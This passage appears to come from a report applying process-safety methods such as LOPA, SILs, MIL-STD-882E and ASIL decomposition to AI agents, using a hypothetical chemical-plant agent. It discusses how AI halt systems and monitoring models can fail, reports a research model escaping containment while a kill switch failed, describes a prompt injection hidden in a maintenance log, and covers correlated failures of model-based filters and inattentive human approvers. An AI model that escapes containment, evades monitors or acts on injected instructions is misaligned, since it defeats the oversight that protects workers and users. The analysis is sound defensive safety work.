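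These rules guard against failures like one in the UK, where a vapour recovery unit overfilled with petrol. These units capture the petrol vapour that escapes when tankers and storage tanks are filling. According to *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023), a bulletin from the Health and Safety Executive, the country's workplace safety regulator, the overfill protection depended on the ordinary control system, so when the control system failed, the protection failed too. A LOPA that multiplied the two failure probabilities would have badly underestimated the chance of both failing together.

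The plant agent writes its set-points through the ordinary control system, and nobody built either one to the safety standard, so the same limits apply to the agent. The assumed rate of 0.2 dangerous set-points a year is 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is just within the limit. If the owner cited six good months and wrote 0.01 a year instead, they would be claiming that the agent is a SIL 1 system. Kenexis makes the same point about over-optimistic figures for control loops, and adds that the limit still causes complaints in LOPA meetings.

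An agent arguably deserves more credit than a control loop. A control loop compares one reading with one target, whereas an agent could detect that the cooling water is warmer than in the last 200 batches and warn someone an hour before any alarm. A good model might also miss fewer alarms than a tired operator does.

But the limits reflect what people can demonstrate, which is harder for an agent than for an ordinary controller. Redmill notes that testing can barely demonstrate a dangerous failure rate of once a year, or about 10⁻⁴ an hour. The limit for control systems is ten times stricter. Ordinary controllers have decades of service behind them and run the same program from year to year. An agent's model may be a few months old, and its supplier may replace it before anyone has collected a year of data.

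The existing limits therefore look generous when applied to an agent. A cautious owner would treat 10⁻⁵ per hour as the best failure rate that can be claimed for the agent, and only with evidence. The owner would also give it no credit as a protection layer until there are records of how often it catches real problems. The agent should never get credit for catching its own mistakes, because if it misread the reactor when it chose the set-point, it may well misread it again when it checks.

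The agent acts through the same control system that generates the high-temperature alarm, so the plant has already reached the two-item limit. A cap on set-points inside that system would be a sensible precaution, but the owner could claim a further factor of ten for it in the LOPA only if the cap were on separate equipment built to the safety standard.

### Writing the requirement down

The team then records the figure in a specification. For each safety function, the specification needs to state what triggers it, what it does, what the safe state is, how quickly it must reach that state, and what integrity it requires. The same five headings can help with safety functions for AI, including one that OpenAI introduced in 2026.

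OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping models running on the company's research computers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a November report on a Chinese news site, explains how it works. Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the model under training or test. If they find something worrying, they can raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job tries to run the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. Stored copies of these permissions can delay the stop by up to 35 seconds, and OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay.

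| Item | Reactor trip (assumed figures) | Control Room |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reactor temperature above 85 °C | A decision to stop or pause a job |
| Action | Cuts the power that holds the feed valve open | Refuses the job's next request to run the model |
| Safe state | Feed valve closed | No further output from the model |
| Response time | 10 seconds | At most 35 seconds |
| Integrity | PFD of 0.05 or lower | 凤凰网 reports no figure |

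The first four rows are as clear as those of many industrial trips. Control Room also resembles the spring-loaded valve in that the job loses permission to run if Control Room breaks down or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, which removes a whole class of dangerous failures.

The missing figure is the chance that a halt fails when somebody needs it. A time limit can't replace that figure, because a trip that works only half the time meets no SIL, even if it closes in ten seconds whenever it works. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that in September 2026 an OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment and the company's kill switch failed. That single failure doesn't give a failure rate without a count of the times the switch worked.

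A figure for the switch alone would not be enough, because a SIL covers the whole chain from sensor to valve. Here the sensor is usually a monitoring model. If it misses one dangerous episode in ten, the complete function has a PFD of at least 0.1, which falls short of SIL 1 however reliable the switch is. OpenAI also counts the 35 seconds from the decision to intervene, so the full response time must include the time a monitor or a person takes to reach that decision.

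"No further output" is a reasonable safe state for the research jobs OpenAI built Control Room for, apart from any programs the model has already started. It would be a poor one for the plant agent. If the halt system cuts the agent off just after it has set 95 °C, the control system will keep heating the reactor to 95 °C. Redmill complains that most advice on SILs ignores the hazards that a safety system creates, such as a fire system releasing suffocating fire suppressant into a room full of people when there is no fire. The plant's equivalent would be a halt that stops the agent halfway through cooling a batch. The halt system's specification should therefore name a safe state for the reactor as well as for the model, such as "agent stopped, feed valve closed, cooling on full".

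### Analysts who disagree

Two competent teams can assign different levels to the same function. In December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England overflowed, and the vapour exploded. Investigators recommended automatic overfill protection, separate from the tank's gauges, and an official task group proposed LOPA as the common way to set the protection's SIL. Companies had to finish their assessments by June 2007. A draft paper by UKOPA (2008), an association of British pipeline operators, records that regulators checked a sample and found fundamental errors.

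The problem was serious enough for HSE to commission a study of the calculations themselves, *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009). Typical weaknesses in the assessments of that period were poor data and inconsistent treatment of layers that depended on the initiating event, even though the assessments covered fuel tanks, which engineers have understood for a century.

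Redmill had predicted some of this. SILs seem to offer simple rules, and Redmill thought the apparent simplicity was tempting practitioners to skip the safety analysis and go straight to the level. The agent example shows how much a single guess can matter:

| Dangerous set-points a year (a guess) | PFD the trip needs | Level of the trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.5 | None |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | SIL 1 |
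| 2 | 0.005 | SIL 2 |

A tenfold error in either direction is quite possible for a new model, and across that range the required integrity level goes from no SIL to SIL 2.

There are decent replies to this objection. LOPA at least shows where two teams disagree. They can compare their assumptions, find that one used 0.02 and the other 2, and argue about that, which they couldn't do with two gut feelings about whether the agent is "safe enough". They can also assume the worse figure and buy the better trip, since the extra cost of a SIL 2 trip over a SIL 1 trip may be small compared with the cost of a reactor. Practice can also improve. After Buncefield, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* included a long appendix on how to apply LOPA to an overflowing tank. People who assess agents would need equally specific guidance.

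Redmill's own advice was to keep SILs but treat them as a convenient shorthand. Anyone who has done the analysis properly already has the failure probability and could write that down instead. This advice seems wise for agents, because the next engineer can see what to check from "The trip needs a PFD of 0.05, assuming no more than 0.2 dangerous set-points a year" but not from "SIL 1".

### Harms without an agreed limit

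LOPA requires a tolerable frequency, and accepted figures exist for deaths at work. HSE has long treated a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year as the most any worker should face. But much of the harm AI agents do is of other kinds, such as deleted data, leaked secrets, fraud and false reports to the police, and nobody has settled how often these are tolerable.

This is less of an obstacle when the harm falls on the owner. The process industries have the same problem with damaged equipment, and IEC provides versions of the risk graph for environmental damage and loss of assets, with advice on functions whose failure would cause more than one kind of loss. The plant's owner could decide that a leak of a secret recipe would cost €2 million and that one leak in 50 years is bearable. If the agent would leak it once in five years without safeguards, the safeguards have to stop nine leaks out of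 ten.

Setting a tolerable rate of loss is harder when someone else bears the loss. A bank that decides to tolerate one fraud per thousand customers is accepting losses that fall on its customers. Regulators and courts took decades to work out who may set such limits for deaths, and how. Until that is settled for fraud or privacy, the tolerable rate in an agent's layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is the owner's opinion.

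Multiplying probability by severity stops being useful for the most extreme harms. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for the most capable AI models, points out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. Any nonzero probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so a careful design and a careless one would have the same calculated risk.

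The paper uses the UK legal principle that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The developer has to keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost far more than it is worth, rather than compare the risk with a fixed target. Developers can act on this rule, but it does not settle whether they should deploy the model at all. British practice applies ALARP below an upper limit on risk, above which the activity stops whatever the safeguards cost, and that limit is missing here.

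ALARP is also hard to reconcile with SILs. Redmill observes that engineers choose a SIL at the start of a project, before designers have compared the options and costs that determine what is reasonably practicable. If the calculation gives SIL 1 but a SIL 2 trip costs little more, UK law may well require the SIL 2 trip. The calculated level is then a minimum, and the plant's operators have to review it whenever safeguards get cheaper.

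### Attackers

The figure of 0.2 a year covers mistakes, not attacks, which don't come at a steady rate. An attacker could use prompt injection, hiding an instruction to raise the temperature of reactor 1 in a maintenance log that the agent reads. This might never be tried, or it might be tried 40 times in one night after someone posts a method online, and past data are little help in predicting which.

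One response is to leave out the frequency of attack, assume that the attack has succeeded, and check what protection is left. With the figures above, the operator, relief valve and trip would fail together with a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or once in 20,000 attacks. Even one attack a year would therefore lead to five times the tolerable frequency. The calculation also holds only if the attacker leaves the layers alone. A clever attacker would wait until the relief valve was out for maintenance, or get the agent to suspend the alarm first.

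Process engineers have faced this problem since control systems went online. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires a security risk assessment that covers deliberate attacks, and Ed Marszal of Kenexis helped develop a method for it called Security Process Hazard Analysis (PHA) Review. The review team goes back through the hazard study and marks every cause that someone could trigger through a computer and every safeguard that someone could disable through one. If an attacker could trigger the cause of a serious scenario and disable all of its safeguards, the team adds a safeguard that can't be disabled through a computer, such as a mechanical relief valve or a hard-wired relay trip.

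This approach suits agents well because it needs no base rate and no theory of how the model goes wrong. At the plant, anyone who can influence the agent can alter the set-point and the alarm, but not the relief valve or the trip. The owner should keep it that way, even if letting the agent reset the trip would one day be convenient. The approach is less useful for an agent that handles money or data, where few safeguards are mechanical. The nearest equivalents are limits that the agent's credentials can't change, such as a daily cap on payments at the bank.

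### Protection layers for general-purpose AI

Unlike the plant's agent, which works in one place with known hazards, a general-purpose model might help with homework, tax returns and network security within the same minute. Its developers usually call the measures that keep it from doing harm "guardrails". University of York's *New white paper* (2024) introduces a paper that questions whether the idea of guardrails is too simple and looks to safety engineering for something more specific. One candidate is protection layers like those of a process plant.

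Developers already have most of the necessary safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes its approach as defence in depth, combining alignment of the model, isolated environments, safeguards that block harmful outputs, and monitoring. To treat these as protection layers in the LOPA sense, developers would also have to state which event each layer is meant to stop and how often it fails to do so, and show that the layers do not fail together.

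The second obligation is likely to be hard to meet. Suppose a model's training, a filter on requests and a filter on answers each let through one harmful request in ten. If they fail independently, one in 1,000 gets past all three. But both filters may be language models too, and wording that gets past the main model is then more likely to get past them. If each filter misses half of the requests that have already got past the main model and any earlier filter, one in 40 gets through (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025), although a diagram of the layers would look the same in both cases.

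*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Paterson, Ryan and colleagues, 2025), a later and broader approach from researchers at York, sets out how to argue that a whole system is safe, whether the AI inside it is narrow or general-purpose. Looking at the whole system helps with a weakness of LOPA, which has to start from a particular cause and a particular harm. The owner of a chemical plant can list these for one reactor and knows whether the relief valve works, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't list them for every customer.

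## Choosing how much autonomy each function gets

Once the owner knows what integrity a function requires, they decide how far the agent may carry it out alone. A person who checks each action catches some of the agent's errors before they do harm. If the owner removes that person, the agent or the equipment behind it has to be more reliable to keep the risk the same. More autonomy therefore raises the required integrity, so the integrity an owner can demonstrate limits how much autonomy the agent may have.

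### Control categories in a military standard

The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, has stated this link explicitly since 2012. Software has no failure rate, so engineers instead use how much control it has over hazardous equipment. They put each software function in one of five control categories, then combine the category with the severity of the harm to get a criticality index, where 1 demands the most work.

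| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, and nothing can reliably step in before harm occurs | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls it but leaves time for independent safeguards, or shows information an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
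| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but nobody has to act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous equipment nor supplies safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

"Catastrophic" includes any death and any loss of $10 million or more. At index 1, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test the software in depth for safety. Index 2 omits the code analysis, and index 3 also omits the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires none of this work.

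If the plant agent writes set-points directly, the alarm, the relief valve and the trip still have time to act, so the function is in category 2. Its index is 1 because a burst vessel can kill. If a person has to confirm each change, the function moves to category 3 and the index to 2, so the developer no longer has to analyze the code. This would save only a little work for ordinary software, but a learned model's decisions depend on billions of numerical weights that no reviewer can read line by line, so the owner probably can't do the index 1 work at all. The remaining choices are to keep the person confirming changes or to have a manager formally accept a high risk, which the standard allows.

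Software that only gives advice can fall in the same category as software that moves valves. If the operator knows the cooling flow only from the agent's answers and has to act on them at once, "answers questions" is in category 2. A separate flow gauge could move it to the less strict category 3 or 4. The matrix is also coarse, because categories 1 and 2 both lead to index 1 in the catastrophic column, so safeguards that have time to act don't improve the index there.

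*Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) calls the use of these categories a unique feature of the standard. The standard is probably the closest precedent for allocating autonomy by function, because engineers assign the categories to software functions rather than to whole systems.

The edition in force is MIL-STD-882E with light amendments. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists the September 2023 amendment as active and the most current. In a Pentagon presentation, *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) link the amendment to a plan for reducing harm to civilians. They also report that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that a new edition, 882F, would follow if the department approved it. An Air Force test centre's rules from May 2026 still refer to Change 1.

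### Scales made for AI agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines its five levels by the part the user plays:

1. As an operator, the user does the planning and most of the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the work with the agent and can take over at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice while the agent plans and acts.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck or wants to do something consequential.
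5. As an observer, the user can read the logs and switch the agent off, but nothing else.

The middle levels describe how two parties share a whole task, so they are awkward to apply to an action as small as one set-point change. The approver level fits better because the user can specify beforehand which actions need approval. The plant's owner could require approval for set-point changes but not for answers.

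The scheme for certifying agents is less suited to setting autonomy function by function. An outside body would issue a certificate stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and surroundings. A single certificate for the plant agent would either limit its autonomy in answering questions to the level suitable for suspending alarms, or let it suspend alarms as freely as it answers questions.

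The proposed test is more useful than the certificate. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help, and the user becomes more involved in each round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. An owner could run the test separately for maintenance orders and for set-points. But a set-point one degree too high lowers the success rate as much as one 40 degrees too high, so the owner would have to count dangerous errors separately and take the acceptable rate for them from the hazard analysis.

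Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) also has five levels, but it grades whole agents so that courts can decide how much of the liability for harm should move from the user to the developer.

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has three levels, each with two parts. At level 1 the AI assists a person, by supplying information (1A) or by supporting a decision (1B). At level 2 they work as a team, with the person keeping full authority over what the AI does (2A) or sharing some of it (2B). At level 3 the AI decides and acts by itself, and a person either can override it (3A) or can't (3B). EASA's detailed guidance of 2024 stops at level 2. Since these levels depend on who does which task and who has authority over it, an engineer can apply them to single functions. The plant agent would be at 1A when it reports a temperature, at 1B when it proposes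 a set-point, and at 2A or higher once it writes set-points itself. (ISO/IEC's usage levels for AI in safety functions are a separate scheme.)

### Permission and capability at ExxonMobil

In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil describe the scheme closest to actual plant practice. They think other scales confuse what an agent can do with what it should be allowed to do, so they use two scales.

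| Level | Allowed autonomy (A) | Capability (C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person calls the agent for one small task at a time | Recognises patterns and returns results when called |
| 2 | The agent advises, and people carry out every action | Reasons well enough to help with decisions |
| 3 | The agent carries out multi-step work under supervision | Plans and uses tools to finish a task that someone has defined |
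| 4 | The agent pursues a goal within fixed limits, and nobody approves the steps | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal |
| 5 | The agent makes decisions within a policy, without human intervention | Runs, monitors and adapts a whole operation |

A review team first grades the agent's capability, and the agent's autonomy level can't exceed its capability level. The team then asks whether the risk at that autonomy level is acceptable and, if not, considers a lower one. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the company has to redesign the application. The team assesses risk with the company's existing questionnaires, and a team that wants numerical estimates could use a layer of protection analysis (LOPA) at this step.

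One of the company's deployed agents repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. When asked to "find and fix data gaps", it locates a gap, reads the logs to find out why it arose, and starts a job that fills in the missing data. That makes it C4, but the company runs it at A3, with a supervisor approving the consequential steps, because a badly chosen repair job can corrupt other data that depends on the same source. A second system answers engineers' questions about oil wells, drawing on about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but runs at A2, as an adviser only, because nobody can undo the mistake once wrongly sized equipment is down a well.

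In both cases the company set one level for the whole system. But Zheng and colleagues expect individual workflows in the second system to move up to A3 without a new capability assessment as methods for checking them improve, so allowed autonomy can vary by function. They are right to grade capability for the whole system, because the data agent's parts are only C3 individually but reach C4 together.

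The cap is harder to defend. The reactor trip only compares one number with a limit, so on this scale it would be C1 and could act only when a person called it. Yet it is the most autonomous device on the site, and people trust it because it does so little. The framework is meant for AI agents, but the example still shows that capability measures how much a system can attempt, not how rarely it fails. An agent could be C4 and still write a dangerous set-point every month. For the plant agent, the cap on each function should depend on the integrity the owner has demonstrated for that function.

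### What an approver is worth

The LOPA for the plant agent assumed 0.2 dangerous set-points a year with nobody approving them, and it called for a trip with a PFD of 0.05, which is SIL 1. Suppose the owner now has a person approve every set-point, and this person stops nine bad ones out of ten. Only 0.02 a year reach the reactor. The operator still misses one alarm in ten and the relief valve still fails one time in 100, so without a trip the vessel would burst

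0.02 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00002 times a year.

The owner tolerates 0.00001, so the trip can be allowed to fail half the times it is needed. A probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.5 is well outside SIL 1, which starts at 0.1, so on paper the approver has replaced the safety-rated trip.

The trip's target is 0.05 divided by the share of bad set-points that the approver lets through. If a less careful approver misses eight out of ten, the target is 0.05 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.06, and the plant needs SIL 1 again. The requirement changes at the point where the approver misses half, which gives a target of 0.1.

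| Who checks the set-point | PFD the trip needs | Level of the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.05 | SIL 1 |
| An approver who misses 8 in 10 | 0.06 | SIL 1 |
| An approver who misses 5 in 10 | 0.1 | Border of SIL 1 |
| An approver who misses 1 in 10 | 0.5 | None |
| An approver who misses 1 in 10 and also answers the alarm | 0.05 | SIL 1 |

Owners are most likely to get the last row wrong. With one operator on a night shift, the same person approves the set-points and responds to the high-temperature alarm, so the two layers don't fail independently. An operator who approved 95 °C because it seemed reasonable will probably expect a high reading and may dismiss the alarm as a nuisance, and one who approved it because they were exhausted won't be much better at responding to alarms. The cautious option is to claim only one of the two credits, which puts the trip back at 0.05, as if there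 were no approver.

This may be slightly too strict, since an alarm does give the operator new information. If the operator missed half the alarms that followed their own mistaken approvals, the trip's target would be 0.1, on the border of SIL 1. But nobody has measured how often operators at the plant miss these alarms, and an owner who wants both credits can get them more safely by having someone else approve.

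An approver may be more useful for starting with little evidence than for replacing the trip. With the SIL 1 trip and no approver, the agent was allowed at most one dangerous set-point in 36,500 changes. If a separate approver stops nine out of ten dangerous set-points, the limit relaxes to one in 3,650, which the owner can test for much sooner.

### How carefully people review what agents do

The calculation turns on how many bad actions an approver stops, and studies from 2026 suggest that nine out of ten is optimistic.

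Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of how often people refuse dangerous commands. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, used to ask its user before running most commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused that command 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

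Anthropic was comparing people with an automated check that it was about to make the default, so it had an interest in the people doing badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. Still, Anthropic's figures from real use are consistent with the test results. Users approve 97% of requests to run something, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

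The automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study, far more than the testers did. That cuts the number getting through by a factor of about nine, slightly short of the factor of ten that LOPA analysts usually want from a protection layer. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. This is sensible as an extra check, but the study's results make it hard to rely on.

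Other experiments found more careful reviewers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve or reject each action blocked 59.6% of these. Some of the seven were mild, and most participants let the assistant ring the airport to confirm a flight. Only about a third approved the permanent deletion of an old timesheet, but that rate would be far too high for unrequested changes to set-points.

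The design of an approval request also affects how many unsafe actions people approve. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. With a short description of the action, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. When the screen also showed the user's original instructions, the history of the file and a sentence on what the action would bring about, they approved 24.2%. Decisions took about twice as long, and approval of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. With a plain log of the same facts, people approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests, so most of the improvement came from the extra information. The further gain from organising the facts around the consequence could be chance.

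Many real requests are closer to the short description. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative. Someone who approves "python3 setup.py", for example, allows whatever is in that script to run.

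None of these people were plant operators, but it is worth putting their results into the calculation to see how much turns on them.

| Reviewers who perform like those of | Bad actions let through | PFD the trip needs | Level of the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 86% | 0.06 | SIL 1 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 55% | 0.09 | SIL 1 |
| Yan, approving every action | 40% | 0.12 | None |
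| Hossain and colleagues, consequence shown | 24% | 0.21 | None |

An experienced operator may well judge a request about a reactor temperature better than a stranger judges a shell command. But bad requests would be much rarer at the plant than in the experiments. They made up half of the requests that Hossain and colleagues used and seven of Yan's 18, whereas an agent good enough to be worth using at the plant would make one bad request in thousands. An approver could work there for years without seeing one, and it is hard to believe that anyone would read the 30,000th request as carefully as the first.

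Safety engineers have long been wary of this kind of safeguard. *MIL-STD-882E* ranks procedures and training as the least effective way to reduce risk, after redesign, engineered devices and warnings. Under the standard, engineers should avoid relying on procedures and training alone for catastrophic and critical hazards. Arnold Engineering Development Complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), which sets out the test centre's rules, puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work at between 0.001 and 0.1. It also limits how low an accident probability engineers may claim when a main safeguard depends on a person.

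So the plant's owner shouldn't assume a figure of 0.1 for the approver. The owner could measure it with Anthropic's method, by occasionally sending the approver requests with obviously dangerous temperatures and counting how many the approver approves. Software would make sure that these requests can never reach the reactor. Until there are enough results, it is safest to assume that the approver catches nothing and that the trip has to be SIL 1.

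Having people approve whole plans instead of individual changes might also improve oversight. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than danger, but people evidently read plans. An operator who reviewed the temperature programme for a whole batch once, before it started, might catch more problems than one who clicked through 20 changes a day. Conventional software would then have to hold the agent to the approved programme.

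### Actions that can be undone

Owners also have to choose which actions to send to an approver, whose attention is limited. A common criterion is whether someone can undo the action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by reversibility and by how much damage a mistake would do. Software blocks the dangerous ones, approves the low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners also consider what could go wrong and whether they could reverse it, and suggests that permission requests should show this information.

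Zheng and colleagues also use the criterion. At A3, an action needs a person's approval, a way to reverse it, or some other means of limiting the harm. They count a change to source code as reversible because the earlier version still exists, and they count control commands for a chemical process as irreversible.

A set-point change can be irreversible even though anyone can change 95 °C back to 60 °C in a few seconds. By then the heat is already in the vessel, and once the reaction is running away, a lower set-point won't stop it. A mistake is reversible only if somebody will notice it and can reverse its effect before the harm occurs.

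By that test, the plant's owner can make some functions more reversible. A maintenance order does nothing until a crew acts on it, so the maintenance system could hold the agent's night-time orders until a supervisor sees them in the morning. If the alarm system ends every suspension after 15 minutes, a wrongly silenced alarm comes back without anybody remembering it. The owner can't do much to make answers reversible, however. An operator may already have acted on a wrong cooling flow, and nobody can take back a secret recipe once the agent has revealed it.

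A team can count reversibility twice if it rates a bad set-point as less severe because the operator can reverse it, then also claims a tenfold risk reduction for the operator's response to the alarm. Both rely on the same person's action, so a LOPA should include the operator only as a protection layer, not in the severity rating.

### A mixed allocation

For the plant agent, the result might look like this.

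| Function | What the agent may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers questions from plant data | Answers alone | Operators can see temperature and cooling flow on a separate display |
| Files maintenance orders | Files alone | A person confirms before anything goes out of service |
| Changes temperature set-points | Proposes, and a person approves | The SIL 1 trip stays, and the owner measures how many bad set-points the approver catches |
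| Suspends alarms | Asks first | Suspensions end after 15 minutes, and the alarm system refuses any request for the high-temperature alarm on a running reactor |

The agent could later change set-points alone if the owner had good evidence that it writes fewer than one dangerous set-point in five years. The owner would also need a way to withdraw that permission, for example when the supplier changes the model.

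A reasonable objection to setting autonomy function by function is that it will confuse the people who work with the agent. The agent uses the same chat window and tone throughout, but acts alone on some functions and waits for approval on others. An operator who has watched it file maintenance orders all week may assume that it has also lowered the temperature, when that request is still waiting for approval. *Defining AI Agents* cites a study by Shome and colleagues (2026) in which people using agents were unsure of their own role, and some misjudged when they had to take over. People may also not notice the problem. Yan's participants felt equally in control under three different permission systems, although one let through clearly more of the unwanted actions than the others.

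If every function had the same level of autonomy, a level strict enough for set-points would require the operator to approve every answer and order, and the operator would soon do so without reading them. A level loose enough for answers would let the agent suspend alarms by itself.

Yan's results don't support the idea that people read requests more carefully when they get fewer of them, so a mixed allocation won't necessarily save the operator's attention for the requests that matter. One group in the study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Requests fell from 18 to about 11 per person, yet this group approved 67% of the unwanted actions it was asked about, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action. Yan cautions that the comparison isn't clean, because the rules determined which requests people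 saw.

Keeping the allocation simple would reduce the confusion. Three settings (acts alone, asks first, not allowed) are enough for the plant, and the control room display should show which one applies and whether a request is still waiting. The owner should also avoid adjusting the settings too finely. For example, a set-point change needs more integrity at night, so the calculation could justify a stricter setting then than during the day. Using the night setting during the day as well is less convenient, but operators would not have to remember which setting was in force, which a tired person at the end of a shift could easily get wrong.

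## Dividing a requirement between independent parts

Some functions need a safety integrity level that nobody can demonstrate for a learned model. Engineers have long worked around this problem in other equipment by dividing the requirement between two parts, a method called decomposition. If an accident can happen only when both parts fail, neither has to be as dependable as a single part would. This works only if the parts fail independently.

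The layer of protection analysis (LOPA) for the reactor relied on the same idea when it multiplied the failure probabilities of the operator, the relief valve and the trip. Software has no failure rate to multiply, so the standards have separate rules for dividing an integrity level.

### Rules for cars, plants and aircraft

The car industry's rules are the most explicit. Part 9 of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), allows these combinations, where QM again means ordinary quality management.

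| Level the hazard requires | Levels of the two parts |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C and A, or B and B, or D and QM |
| ASIL C | B and A, or C and QM |
| ASIL B | A and A, or B and QM |
| ASIL A | A and QM |

*Assisted Assignment of Automotive Safety Requirements*, by Azevedo, Parker and colleagues, gives the rule behind the table. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the levels of the two parts must add up to at least the original level.

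The main reason to divide a requirement is to save money. Azevedo and colleagues use a rough cost scale of 0, 10, 20, 40 and 50 from QM to D, because anecdotal evidence suggests that the biggest jump is between B and C. On that scale, one part at D costs 50, while two parts at B cost 40 together. But the number of possible allocations grows quickly. For a single wheel of an electronic braking system with two hazards, their software found 125.

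Engineers write the original level in brackets as a reminder that some of the work stays at that level, so half of a divided ASIL D requirement might be "B(D)". Under the current vocabulary in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), safety reviews, audits and assessments stay at the level of the original goal. The second edition of Part 9, also from 2018, has more guidance on failures that affect both parts, and ISO has marked it for revision.

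IEC 61508 has a simpler rule about systematic capability, its grade for how well developers have kept design faults out. Two independent elements of the same grade can together count as one grade higher, provided that a fault in one alone can't defeat the safety function. Engineers may use this rule only once, so four elements of grade 1 can't get past grade 2. The car rules let them divide a requirement repeatedly, so four parts at ASIL A could in principle meet an ASIL D requirement.

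Under ARP4754B, an industry guideline for developing aircraft systems, engineers have two options when a catastrophic failure can happen only if two independent parts both have errors. They can develop one part to DAL A and the other to at least C, or both to B. The car rules are looser because they allow an ASIL D part to be paired with one developed under only ordinary quality management.

### A motor that must not start at speed

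*Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition* (Favaro and Piovesan, 2011) works through a typical case. A processor in a car reads several sensors and controls when a motor runs. Starting the motor by mistake is an ASIL D hazard only when the car is above a certain speed. At first, the sensors, the processor and the motor's drive circuit all inherit ASIL D.

Before dividing a requirement, Favaro and Piovesan ask which parts could cause the accident by themselves. This kind of motor turns only if it receives precisely timed signals, which a broken drive circuit couldn't produce by chance. The circuit therefore drops to QM without decomposition.

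They then add a speed sensor and a small program that blocks the motor above the speed limit. Running that program on the main processor doesn't lower any levels, because it shares an operating system, firmware and memory with the program it checks. Proving that a fault in these shared parts could never disable both programs would take too much work. So they move the check to a separate chip, which has its own clock and power supply and cuts off the drive circuit above the limit. The chip has no operating system and costs about a tenth as much as a full processor.

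The chip now takes D(D) and the processor takes QM(D). This saves a great deal even though one part is still at ASIL D, because the demanding work applies to a chip simple enough to check thoroughly, and the complicated processor needs only ordinary quality management. Favaro and Piovesan also considered two processors at ASIL B, each with its own software, but rejected the idea as prohibitively expensive.

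The plant already has something like this division. Under the car industry's scoring, a dangerous set-point at night was ASIL D, so by analogy the trip takes D(D) and the agent takes QM(D). ISO recommends giving the higher level to the safety mechanism, because such mechanisms are usually smaller and simpler than whatever they guard against. The LOPA gave a similar result, with a safety-rated trip and an agent below SIL 1.

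### Levels are not probabilities

The levels in the table combine by addition, with A counted as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4. Delegation Risk Framework's *ASIL Decomposition (Automotive)*, a web page that applies the idea to delegating tasks, instead multiplies probabilities. It treats ASIL B as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ and multiplies two of them to get 10⁻⁸ for ASIL D. The page also lets two parts at ASIL A make up a C, which isn't one of ISO's combinations, since two As add up to 2 and a C requires 3.

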